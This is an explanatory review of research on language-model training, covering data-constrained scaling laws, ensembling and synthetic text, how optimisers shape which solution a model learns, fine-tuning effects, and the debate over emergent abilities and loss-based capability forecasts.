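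To express this as an amount of data, the team fitted a curve to the standard approach's best results at 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. Based on that curve, the standard approach would need 5.17 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17. That figure compares a real baseline with an infinite ensemble of infinitely large models. The best ensemble the team trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, was equivalent to giving the standard approach 3.75 times as much text.

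Training the five models took a lot of compute. If each made 16 passes over the text, as the team's rule of thumb implies, the total was about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the 6ND formula, or some 11,000 times what a compute-optimal model would use for a single pass over the same text.

The fitted curves suggest that the saving in data would stay about the same with more text. But a set of 30 trillion tokens is nearly 20,000 times larger than the largest one tested. If a fivefold saving held at that scale, and training sets kept growing 2.4-fold a year, it would delay the full use of human text by about two years.

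Running a large ensemble also takes a lot of compute, but distillation can compress it into a smaller model. The ensemble, called the teacher, writes text, and a new model, called the student, trains on a mixture of that text and the original. Kim's team distilled eight models of 300 million parameters into one. The student's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best model of the student's size trained without distillation.

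The gains carried over to tests of ability. When the team gave Llama 3.2 3B further training in mathematics, an ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on the full 73 billion. The paper calls this a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. That probably overstates the gain, because about half of the improvement at 4 billion tokens came from smaller batches and repeating the data, while the 73-billion-token run used the original settings.

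Weak regularisation also distorted comparisons between ordinary models and diffusion language models, which learn by filling in randomly masked tokens. Earlier studies had found that diffusion models did better when text was scarce. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found the same with 100 million tokens and the usual weight decay, with a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 for the diffusion model and 3.42 for the ordinary one, so most of the diffusion model's advantage had come from comparing it with a poorly regularised baseline. Training ordinary models on masked as well as normal text gave a small further gain on top of strong weight decay, equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique data.

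### When more passes do harm

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, treat overfitting as a separate cost. They count repeated tokens at full value in the data term, then add a penalty. The simplest version is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

Doubling the number of repeats or the size of the model doubles the penalty, and doubling the amount of unique text halves it. P measures how badly a training recipe overfits. In the most detailed version, each repeat does more harm than the one before.

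The team then trained the configurations that three different laws predicted would be best. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the results were:

| Law | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

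Muennighoff's team recommended smaller models and more passes over the data. Lovelace and colleagues recommend the opposite once compute is plentiful, and they attribute the disagreement to the constants in Muennighoff's scaling law. Muennighoff's team took its basic Chinchilla constants from Hoffmann's runs instead of fitting them to its own. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation among the team's single-pass runs, while new constants explained 99%. With the new constants, the apparent penalty for large models almost disappears, and the two analyses agree.

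Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%, but it also raised the loss in single-pass training, so it helps only when a developer has a lot of compute relative to the available text. With 250 million unique tokens, the law predicted that it would help above about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, strong weight decay lowered perplexity from 23.1 to 20.3 and changed the recommended configuration from 3 billion parameters and two passes to 1 billion parameters and six passes. The best number of passes therefore depends on the training recipe as well as on the text.

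The overfitting term in *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) depends on model size and unique data but not on the number of passes. Bryant and Liu can leave out the passes because they record the lowest held-out loss during a run, assuming a developer would stop there. Their law had the smallest error in 16 of 18 extrapolation tests. As the price they assigned to data rose, the best plan used less text and more passes. Their law also implies that, for a given amount of text, models above a certain size do worse even with unlimited compute. Kim's team saw no such reversal up to 1.4 billion parameters once it had tuned the weight decay for each size. Bryant and Liu's constants apply to one training recipe at a time, which may explain the difference.

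Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, bring repeated and rephrased text into one law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

D is now the amount of new text, and D′ is the amount of text derived from it. The number η, between 0 and 1, is the value of a derived token relative to a new one. It falls as derived text accumulates, so the total value of the derived text has a ceiling. In Muennighoff's law, this ceiling is about 15 times the original text for every model, but in Qin's fit it falls as models grow. For repeated text at 20 tokens per parameter, Qin's ceiling is about 8 times the original text for a model of 100 million parameters and 4 times for one of 600 million.

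The law divides training into three situations:

- In compute-bound training, more derived text still lowers the loss.
- In data-bound training, derived text has reached its ceiling, and only new text helps.
- In model-bound training, the loss has reached E + A/N^α, and only a larger model helps.

The compute-bound range narrows as models grow. Qin and colleagues conclude that the usual advice to make four passes suits models of about 3 billion parameters at around 20 tokens per parameter, and that larger models or more text call for fewer passes. They extrapolated from models of at most 600 million parameters, and their conclusion may be too pessimistic. Their constants predict that four passes would raise the loss of Muennighoff's 8.7-billion-parameter model by about 2%, but the measured increase was 0.5%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different text and tokenisers.

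### Text written by models

Models can write almost any amount of text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone were producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But a model's output contains no information about the world beyond what the model has learned, unless something else supplies it.

Rephrasing real documents is a mild form of synthetic text. Qin's team used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite each document as questions, tables, lists of frequently asked questions or mathematics problems, producing up to 16 versions per document. At 20 tokens per parameter, rephrasing beat plain repetition for models below about 50 million parameters and lost to it above about 190 million. For a 600-million-parameter model, repetition was clearly better beyond 8 tokens per parameter. The comparison did not count the compute needed to write the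 paraphrases, and this omission favours rephrasing.

This pattern probably arises because the rewriting model had learned from far more text than the small models saw. Its paraphrases would pass on some of that knowledge, which matters less to a larger model trained on more text. A stronger rewriter might therefore help larger models. Qin and colleagues also cite studies that found bigger gains, including training that was 5 to 10 times faster when about 30% of the text was rephrased.

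Kim's team found a gain even when the generated text brought in no outside knowledge. They had a 300-million-parameter model, the teacher, generate text, then trained a new model of the same size, the student, on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The student clearly beat the teacher, and its loss roughly matched 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The process may work like a small ensemble, because the student combines the teacher's predictions with what it learns directly from the real text. If so, it extracts more from the same text without adding any information.

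Training on model output can also make models worse. Villalobos and colleagues cite work by Shumailov and others in which successive models were trained on the output of earlier ones, and the text they produced became more uniform and less realistic. This effect is known as model collapse. Other studies they cite found diminishing or even negative returns from repeated training on synthetic text.

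Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 tokens, and a model learns word frequencies by counting them in 1,000 tokens of text. The word has a 37% chance of not appearing. If it doesn't appear, the model gives it a probability of zero and never writes it, so no later model can learn it from that output. If each new model trains only on 1,000 tokens written by the previous one, about 84% of such words will have vanished after ten generations. Keeping the original text in every training set prevents the words in that text from vanishing, because each keeps some probability.

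Real text in the mixture is thus one difference between the cases that showed gains and those that showed damage. Kim's team credits it with avoiding collapse, and Villalobos and colleagues list several other studies in which mixing or more varied data reduced the harm.

Checking the output is another safeguard. A computer can test whether a program runs, whether a proof is valid or who won a game, and discarding the failures adds information that the model did not have. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems from synthetic data alone, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks relies on the same principle. Most prose has no such test, and although a developer can filter it for quality, a fluent paragraph containing a false claim may well pass.

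## How data and the optimiser decide what a model learns

Two models can have the same loss and still behave very differently. The training data rule out most possible models but rarely leave only one. The architecture, the starting values of the parameters and the optimiser help determine which of the remaining models training produces. Researchers call an optimiser's tendency to reach one good fit rather than another its implicit bias.

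### One observation, two weights

Suppose a model with two parameters predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for an input (x₁, x₂). Its only training example is the input (1, 2) with the answer 5, so it fits the data perfectly whenever

w₁ + 2w₂ = 5

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on a single example with input (1, 2) and target 5. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit this example exactly, including (5, 0), (1, 2) and (−1, 3). If the loss is half the squared error and both weights start at zero, the gradient is the error times the input, which is initially (−5, −10). With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step of gradient descent moves the weights to (0.5, 1), where the prediction is 2.5. Each further step halves the error, and w₂ always moves twice as far as w₁, so the weights approach (1, 2).

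A rule that uses only the signs of the gradient moves both weights by the same amount. If its steps shrink as it approaches a solution, it ends at (5/3, 5/3). Without ε, the small constant in its denominator, Adam does the same here because the gradient for w₂ is always twice the gradient for w₁, and dividing by √v cancels the factor of two.

The solutions (1, 2) and (5/3, 5/3) both have a loss of zero. For the new input (1, 0), the first predicts 1 and the second 1.67, and nothing in the data favours either answer. Each solution is the smallest perfect fit by a different measure. The first has the shortest Euclidean length, √(w₁² + w₂²), and the second has the smallest maximum weight.

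The starting point matters too. From (3, 0), gradient descent ends at (3.4, 0.8) and predicts 3.4 for the new input. The architecture also matters, since a model that forces its two weights to be equal can fit the example only at (5/3, 5/3), whatever the optimiser. Adding a second training example, with the answer 1 for the input (1, 0), would leave (1, 2) as the only weights that fit both, so every optimiser that reached zero loss would end there.

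### What the proofs cover

Mathematicians have proved similar results for linear classifiers, which multiply each input by a weight, add up the products and choose a class by the sign of the total. The proofs assume separable data, where some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. The loss then keeps falling as the weights grow, so the weights keep growing throughout training while their direction approaches a limit.

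A linear classifier is trained on a positive example at (1, 2) and a negative one at (−1, −2). Gradient descent pushes the weights in the direction (1, 2), and Adam without ε pushes them in the direction (1, 1). Both resulting classifiers label the training data correctly. For a new input at (3, −2), using these directions as the weights gives a weighted sum of −1 for gradient descent and 1 for Adam, so the first classifier labels the input negative and the second labels it positive.

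With more examples, the direction of the weights depends on the margin. The margin is the smallest total for any training example, counted as positive if it favours the correct class and negative otherwise, divided by the size of the weights. Gradient descent approaches the direction that has the largest margin with size measured as Euclidean length. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam approaches the one that has the largest margin under the max-norm, which measures size as the largest absolute value of any weight.

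Earlier work had proved that Adam with a positive ε, the usual setup, ends up at the Euclidean solution after all. In *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, Fan and Szepesvári (2026) explain how both results can hold. Early gradients are much larger than ε, so Adam's updates depend mostly on the gradients' signs. As the loss falls, the gradients become much smaller than ε. Adam then divides them by a nearly constant number, so it behaves like gradient descent. By then the weights are large and grow slowly, so changing their direction takes a very long time.

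With a learning rate that falls as 1/√t, where t is the number of steps, the switch comes after a number of steps proportional to the square of ln(1/ε). Getting close to the Euclidean solution takes a number of steps that grows as some power of 1/ε. Reducing ε from 10⁻⁸, a common default, to 10⁻¹⁶ would make the switch take about four times as many steps, but would multiply the number needed to get close to the Euclidean solution by some power of 100 million. A developer who stops training after a realistic number of steps may therefore keep the max-norm solution, even though the theory guarantees the Euclidean one eventually.

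These proofs assume every update uses the whole dataset, but batch size can also change the outcome. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam reaches the Euclidean solution when each update uses one example. Signum, which uses only the sign of the momentum, reaches the max-norm solution at any batch size.

These results show that the optimiser can determine which of several equally good fits a model learns. They do not predict which fit would result in a language model, which has many layers and trains on text that no model can predict perfectly.

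### Changing only the text

The effect of data is easier to measure in language models. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) examined the effect of selecting web pages that resemble particular tests. The researchers took practice questions from ten standard tests and converted them, along with 10 million web documents, into lists of numbers that are close together for similar texts. They ranked the documents by similarity to each question and scored each document by its best rank. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise the top tenth, applied it to a pool of 24 trillion tokens and kept the best-scoring 10%.

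They could not judge the result by training loss, because easy text gives a low loss whether or not the model learns anything useful from it. Instead they trained over 500 models, mostly with 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP, and fitted scaling laws to accuracy on the tests. Matching the data to the tests cut the compute needed for a given average accuracy by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8 relative to the best existing filters, and by 4.7 relative to unfiltered text. Leaked answers probably do not explain this, because matching to the tests' own questions instead of the practice questions made almost no difference (62.4% against 62.3%), and neither did removing overlapping passages from the training text.

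The team also matched the data to one test at a time. The models below all have 7 billion parameters, trained on 140 billion tokens, and differ only in which documents the filter kept. The columns show accuracy in percent.

| Text selected to match | ARC-Easy (school science) | HellaSwag (plausible endings) | MMLU (exam questions) | TriviaQA (trivia) | WinoGrande (pronouns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
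| ARC-Easy | 81.1 | 58.4 | 48.1 | 25.7 | 66.4 |
| HellaSwag | 74.1 | 61.5 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 69.0 |
| MMLU | 78.6 | 50.8 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 69.7 |
| TriviaQA | 76.6 | 50.4 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 65.7 |
| WinoGrande | 69.2 | 59.8 | 27.7 | 21.7 | 72.2 |
| All ten tests | 79.7 | 59.9 | 48.9 | 40.4 | 71.0 |

Each model did best on the test its text matched. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so the models matched to HellaSwag and WinoGrande learned almost nothing that helped on that test.

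Selecting text to match all ten tests avoided most of these losses on those tests, but not on others. On 39 other tests, a model trained this way for longer averaged 44.2, compared with 46.3 for one trained with an existing filter. When the researchers matched the text to those 39 tests instead, the model averaged 46.4 on them and still did as well as the existing filter on the original ten. Selecting data to match a few popular benchmarks may therefore raise a model's scores on them while making it less capable overall.

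The best filter also depends on scale. The researchers estimate that a developer should keep the top 3% of the pool at 10²⁰ FLOP but the top 30% at 10²³ FLOP, though the larger figure is beyond the compute used in their largest runs. Larger models seem to gain more from variety.

The make-up of the pretraining data can change how a developer should divide compute between model size and fine-tuning data. In *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition*, Uslu, Whiteson and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 10.5 million parameters on simulated jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions, then fine-tuned them to identify the kind of particle that started each jet. Without pretraining, the best amount of fine-tuning data grew with compute C as C^0.48. Pretraining on jets from ordinary quarks and gluons barely changed the exponent, but adding jets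 from the decay of hypothetical particles raised it to 0.78. With ten times the compute, the best amount of fine-tuning data is then about 6 times as large, instead of about 3 times.

Every pretraining run used the same number of jets, so the quantity of data cannot explain the change. The proposed explanation is that good pretraining takes the place of some parameters. However, the added jets were both more varied and closer to the final task, and Uslu and colleagues could not tell which difference mattered.

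### Equal loss on text, unequal loss on tasks

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied what determines how well a model does on tasks, given its loss on ordinary text. For over 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training), they plotted task loss, measured only on the correct answers, against loss on ordinary text. For a given setup, the points followed a smooth curve. The researchers then changed one part of the setup at a time to see whether the curve moved.

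The table compares models of about 420 million parameters after training on roughly 8 billion tokens. Changing the training data affected the results a lot, but switching between Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, which processes text quite differently, hardly affected them.

| Training text | Architecture | Average loss on five text collections | Average loss on five tasks | Loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
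| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| C4 (general web pages) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |

The two Llama models have the same average loss on text, but the one trained on educational pages has a much lower loss on the correct MMLU answers. A developer who looked only at the average text loss could not tell the models apart.

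Mayilvahanan and colleagues also report that changing the optimiser settings (the learning rate, its schedule and the weight decay) has a negligible effect. But they excluded their runs with plain Adam, most of which failed to converge, and they did not try Muon or Shampoo. Their result therefore shows that AdamW's settings matter little within the range they tried, but not that a very different optimiser would produce the same kind of model. They also tested the models without fine-tuning, and the differences between optimisers are clearest after fine-tuning.

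### Different optimisers, different networks

*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have judged optimisers too narrowly by focusing on speed. In a problem with a single lowest point, every good optimiser ends up there, so only speed matters. A neural network's loss has many low points, and different optimisers reach different ones. The optimiser therefore helps determine which functions training can reach, among those the architecture can represent.

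In two experiments, the choice of optimiser affected how much a network forgot of what it had learned earlier. In the first, a small network learned to recognise handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled in three different ways, one after another. All runs started from identical weights, with settings tuned separately for each optimiser, and the network trained with Shampoo did best across all three tasks, ahead of SGD and AdamW. In the second, a network saw the digits two at a time, 0 and 1 first, then 2 and 3, and so on. After training with Adam it was accurate only on the last pair, even at lower learning rates, while with Shampoo it kept some accuracy on the earlier pairs.

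The proposed reason is that SGD and Adam calculate each weight's change as though the other weights stayed still. If several weights can correct the same error, all of them move, and together they overshoot. Pascanu and colleagues think this wasted movement spreads what the network learns over more of its capacity, so that later learning disturbs it more. Shampoo partly accounts for how the weights interact, and the network trained with it stored the tasks in fewer dimensions, which fits the explanation.

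Another example is an optimiser designed to produce sparse networks, in which most weights are near zero, even though this makes training slower. It multiplies each weight's update by the weight's own size raised to some power, so small weights barely change unless the loss cannot fall without them. In the two-weight example, suppose the power is 1 and both weights start at 0.01. With small steps they end near (0.16, 2.42), which also fits the observation perfectly. The model now relies almost entirely on the second weight, and it predicts 0.16 for the input (1, 0).

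Pascanu and colleagues accept that a developer could get the same effect by redesigning the network, and the sparse method itself began as a change to the architecture. However, they point out that a developer who fine-tunes an existing model cannot redesign it but can still choose the optimiser. Their experiments are tiny, and they present them as closer to thought experiments than to a new method.

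### Lower loss, worse fine-tuning

Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) compared Muon and AdamW in a much larger experiment on language models, *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*. They pretrained models with 30 million to 600 million parameters on 150 million to 154 billion tokens, then fine-tuned each on four datasets covering mathematics, instructions and music. The experiment included nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs.

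Fine-tuning a model on a new task can damage what it already knows. One study therefore measured two losses after fine-tuning, one on the new task and one on ordinary pretraining text. Higher learning rates favour the new task at the expense of old knowledge, so the study tested a wide range of rates and compared the best combinations of the two losses that each pretrained model could reach.

Muon always gave a lower loss than AdamW before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, Muon was still better if the models had been pretrained on little data, but AdamW was better if they had been pretrained on more. For models of 60 million parameters fine-tuned on mathematics, Muon was better at 2.4 billion pretraining tokens and worse at larger amounts. Larger models needed fewer tokens per parameter for this reversal to occur. It came at 320 tokens per parameter for models of 30 million parameters and at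 10, half the compute-optimal ratio, for models of 600 million. The point of reversal also varied with the fine-tuning dataset. The reversal remained when the pretraining settings were chosen for the best result after fine-tuning instead of the lowest pretraining loss.

Li and colleagues trace the fine-tuning results to how the models score wrong tokens. Suppose a model's last layer gives the correct token a score of 10 and the wrong ones an average of 2. If the wrong tokens' scores have a standard deviation of 2, the correct token is 4 standard deviations above their average. If the standard deviation is 4, the correct token is only 2 standard deviations above, and a disturbance proportional to that spread can more easily lift a wrong token past it. The gap measured in standard deviations was larger for Muon with little pretraining data and for AdamW with a lot, which matches the direction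 of the fine-tuning results.

The team also proved a related result for a simple memory that stores facts in a single matrix. After one update, the ratio for gradient descent divided by the ratio for Muon rises with the number of facts per dimension, towards about 1.18. Simulations of 10,000 steps showed the same trend. The proof uses gradient descent in place of AdamW, so it supports the explanation but does not establish it for language models.

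Muon, like Shampoo, works on whole matrices, so Pascanu's results might suggest the opposite of what Li's team found. But Pascanu's team used the same optimiser for every task in the sequence, whereas Li's team studied how the pretraining optimiser affects a later stage of training. Neither study shows that matrix-based optimisers in general forget more or less than others.

Too much pretraining can also make a model harder to fine-tune, even with a single optimiser. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, however, the 3-trillion-token copy did up to 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token copy on AlpacaEval,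 a test of instruction-following, and about 2% worse on science questions. It performed only as well as a copy with half as much pretraining.

The copies came from one long run, so they also differed in their learning rates. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained small models from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, each with a complete learning-rate schedule. Adding the same amount of random noise to the weights did more damage the longer a model had trained, and eventually the extra damage outweighed the gain from longer training. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate showed the same pattern. Gentler fine-tuning reduces the damage, but the model then learns less of the new task.

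The effect did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. This is weak evidence that larger models are safe, because that model had at most about 430 training tokens per parameter, while the effect in OLMo-1B began at around 2,500. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 lies between them, at about 1,900. An independent replication would be especially useful because the two fine-tuning studies share two researchers.

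### How much the optimiser matters next to the data

At large scale, the optimiser may have only a minor influence on what a model learns compared with the data, and the sizes of the measured effects support this view. Selecting different web pages raised MMLU scores from near chance to 53%, while 700 billion extra tokens of pretraining lowered OLMo-1B's performance after fine-tuning by a few percent. When Wen's team compared AdamW and Muon at 1.2 billion parameters without fine-tuning, the average test scores differed by less than 0.2 points. In the one-layer model of Lee and colleagues, the choice among seven tuned optimisers did not change how fast the loss fell with more data. In the two-weight example, one more observation made the optimiser irrelevant.

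Data can determine only a model's outputs, not the parameter values that produce them. Suppose a model predicts u × v × x. The settings u = 2, v = 2 and u = 4, v = 1 give the same prediction for every input, so no amount of data can distinguish them. But if fine-tuning adds 0.5 to v, the multiplier on x rises from 4 to 5 in the first model and from 4 to 6 in the second. Networks have many such equivalent settings, so pretraining data alone cannot determine how a model will respond to further training.

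In Li's results, the difference between Muon and AdamW after fine-tuning changed sign and then widened as the data grew, and the sign change came earlier in larger models. This also counts against the objection, because the difference should have shrunk towards zero if more data and larger models made the optimiser irrelevant.

The objection seems right about knowledge and skills, where the choice of text has by far the larger measured effect. It is less convincing about how well a model withstands later training, which matters because nearly every model people use has been post-trained. But Li's largest model had 600 million parameters. Kimi K2 has over a thousand times as many, and its developers pretrained it with a variant of Muon and then post-trained it into a usable model. We don't know whether AdamW would have produced a better one.

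## From lower prediction error to new abilities

Scaling laws predict a model's average loss, but users want to know whether it can write a working program or solve an equation. A model that predicts worked solutions well has probably learned some of what it takes to produce them, so loss and ability usually improve together, though not always. In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, Thomas (2026) describes training small models of the same kind as OpenAI's GPT-2. Some had a lower test loss than OpenAI's small model but still did worse after he fine-tuned them to follow instructions. He thought the most plausible explanation was that OpenAI had trained on far more data than is compute-optimal. If so, the effect was the reverse of what Springer's team found in OLMo-1B, which was far more heavily overtrained.

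### How a smooth average can hide a jump

Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a single wrong step makes the answer wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it solves the problem with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting one step right | Loss per step | Correct steps out of ten, on average | Chance that all ten are right | Chance that all fifty are right |
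|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 8 | 11% | 0.001% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 9 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 60% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 90% | 61% |

If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right independently with probability p, raising p from 0.8 to 0.95 increases the average number of correct steps only from 8 to 9.5, but it increases the success rate from about 11% to about 60%. On a fifty-step problem, a model with p = 0.95 still fails more than nine times in ten.

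If each step is one token, the loss on the steps is L = −ln p, and the chance of solving a problem with n steps is

success = e^(−nL)

Success therefore stays near zero until L falls to a few times 1/n, and then rises quickly. Longer problems need a lower loss before success starts to rise. In practice the steps are not independent, and a model that checks its work can recover from a mistake, so success may rise more gradually.

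Averaging the loss over a whole body of text makes the change even harder to see. If such steps make up one token in every 1,000, raising p from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers the overall loss by only 0.00017. In the earlier example of a 10-billion-parameter model, doubling the data from 1 trillion tokens lowered the loss by over 100 times as much. A smooth loss curve could in principle be the sum of thousands of sudden improvements that happen at different scales.

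A jump can also come from the way a model chooses its answer. Suppose the model always gives the most probable answer, and the most probable wrong answer has a probability of 0.32. If the probability of the right answer rises from 0.30 to 0.34, the penalty falls only from 1.20 to 1.08, but the model goes from always getting the question wrong to always getting it right.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

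Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They collected dozens of examples. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when performance rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models showed a similar rise at about 10²³ FLOP.

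Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came from the scoring. Over 92% of the reported cases on BIG-bench used one of two metrics that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. When the team rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, they also found that the smaller models could solve a few problems. A model that solves one problem in 1,000 has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions.

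The reply explains why many of the curves look sharp, but the jumps still matter. A program with one wrong line may be useless, so an all-or-nothing score is the right one for its user. Wei's team had also already noticed that on several tasks the loss kept improving while accuracy stayed flat, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest.

Later work relates abilities to a model's loss rather than to the amount of compute used to train it. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes on the same data and found that models with equal loss had roughly equal test scores, whatever their size. On MMLU and a few other tests, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. This happened even with a metric that gives partial credit, so harsh scoring alone cannot explain it.

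Multiple-choice scores also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options, as Schaeffer and others described in 2024. If the probability of the right answer rises from 1% to 2% while that of the leading wrong answer rises from 2% to 4%, the model still picks the wrong answer. The right answer's share of the two probabilities is still a third, so partial credit based on that share would not show the improvement.

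All-or-nothing metrics and small tests seem to account for many of the reported jumps, but it is still unclear whether some abilities appear abruptly under any measure. Du's result holds only for models trained on the same data, since Mayilvahanan's two Llama models had equal loss on ordinary text but different loss on exam answers.

### Predicting success rates from smaller models

Being able to predict a large training run's score from smaller runs matters more to a developer than whether the curve looks sharp. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested such predictions on problems where the model has to write out a solution instead of choosing from a list. They used Pythia, an open family of eight models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained on up to 300 billion tokens. They tested copies saved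 at different points in training on 128 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset and 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset.

A language model can write a different answer each time, so the team measured pass-at-k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a pass-at-1 of 1% and a pass-at-100 of 63%. They fitted this formula, with separate constants for each k:

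−ln(pass-at-k) = E₀ + C₀/C^a

C is the pretraining compute, and E₀, C₀ and a are constants. Taking the logarithm undoes the exponential in the ten-step example, which turns the sudden climb back into a gradual curve.

Allowing more attempts made the curve steeper. On GSM8K, the exponent a rose from 0.12 with one attempt to 0.375 with 10,000. Halving the compute-dependent part of the left-hand side takes about 300 times as much compute with the lower exponent and about 6 times as much with the higher one. E₀ fell from about 2 to practically zero by around 100 attempts. Small models can therefore have a measurable ability that almost never shows in a single attempt, which fits the 2023 argument about small tests.

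An E₀ of 2 would mean that no amount of compute could raise the success rate on a single attempt above e⁻², or 14%. When the team used model size and training tokens as separate inputs, E₀ was 3.87, which gives a ceiling of 2%. Later models built by other methods solve nearly all such problems, so neither figure is a real limit. Both figures apply to one family of models trained with one recipe, and they depend heavily on the choice of formula.

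Schaeffer and colleagues tested prediction by leaving the models trained with the most compute out of the fit and forecasting the result of the largest run, which used 2.16 × 10²² FLOP. For 1 or 100 attempts, the forecast became reliable once the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute, and the error in −ln(pass-at-k) then levelled off at around 10%. If the true success rate were 5%, an error of that size would give a forecast between 3.7% and 6.7%. For 10,000 attempts, the fit had to include models within a factor of about 30. Treating model size and data separately fitted the existing runs better but did not clearly improve the forecast.

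The team also tried predicting success from the probability that a model gives to a correct worked solution. These forecasts were about as accurate, but the fitted constants were far more stable, settling near their final values even when the fit used only models trained with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. This supports the idea that loss on the right text is closely tied to ability. But to forecast the success of a model that does not exist yet, a forecaster must first predict the probability it will give to those solutions.

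### OpenAI's perplexity series

In November 2026, OpenAI published losses on its own codebase for base models, which have not yet had post-training. Hindustan Times describes the test text as a fixed snapshot, so every model is tested on the same code. In the accompanying post, Pachocki matched levels of loss, or log-perplexity, to abilities. The probabilities in the table are e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model assigns to each correct next token.

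| Log-perplexity | Model | Average probability | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% | Useful chain-of-thought reasoning |
| below 0.8 | Recent models | over 45% | "Transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | Unnamed | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
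| 0.68–0.70 | Future models | about 50% | Unknown |

OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for over a year. Pachocki writes that after the company switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, it began getting solutions to long-standing questions one after another. He thinks pretraining research could produce a similar burst of discoveries as early as 2027.

Over 100 tokens of the test code, the difference of 0.15 between GPT-4 and that model lowers the total penalty by 15, which makes the exact text about 3 million times more probable. Most problems have many acceptable solutions, so solving one doesn't usually require reproducing a particular text word for word. But the calculation shows how a few percentage points per token could decide whether a model succeeds at a long task.

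The levels are descriptions after the fact. Pachocki says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. He names no ability that he expects at 0.68 to 0.70, so the forecast would be hard to prove wrong. thezvi accepts his account of the mathematics but doubts that it shows cause and effect, because so much else was improving at the same time. A cleaner test would give the same post-training to several base models with different losses and compare their abilities.

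### What the curve may distort

The minimum possible loss on OpenAI's code is unknown, so it is unclear how much compute a given drop in loss represents. Suppose the excess loss above the minimum falls as compute grows, with the exponent of about 0.18 implied by the corrected Chinchilla fit. If the minimum is 0.50, going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 13 times as much compute, or an equivalent improvement in methods. If the minimum is 0.65, it takes about 125 times as much. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would then take about 6 times as much compute in the first case and 290 times as much in the second. Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the minimum.

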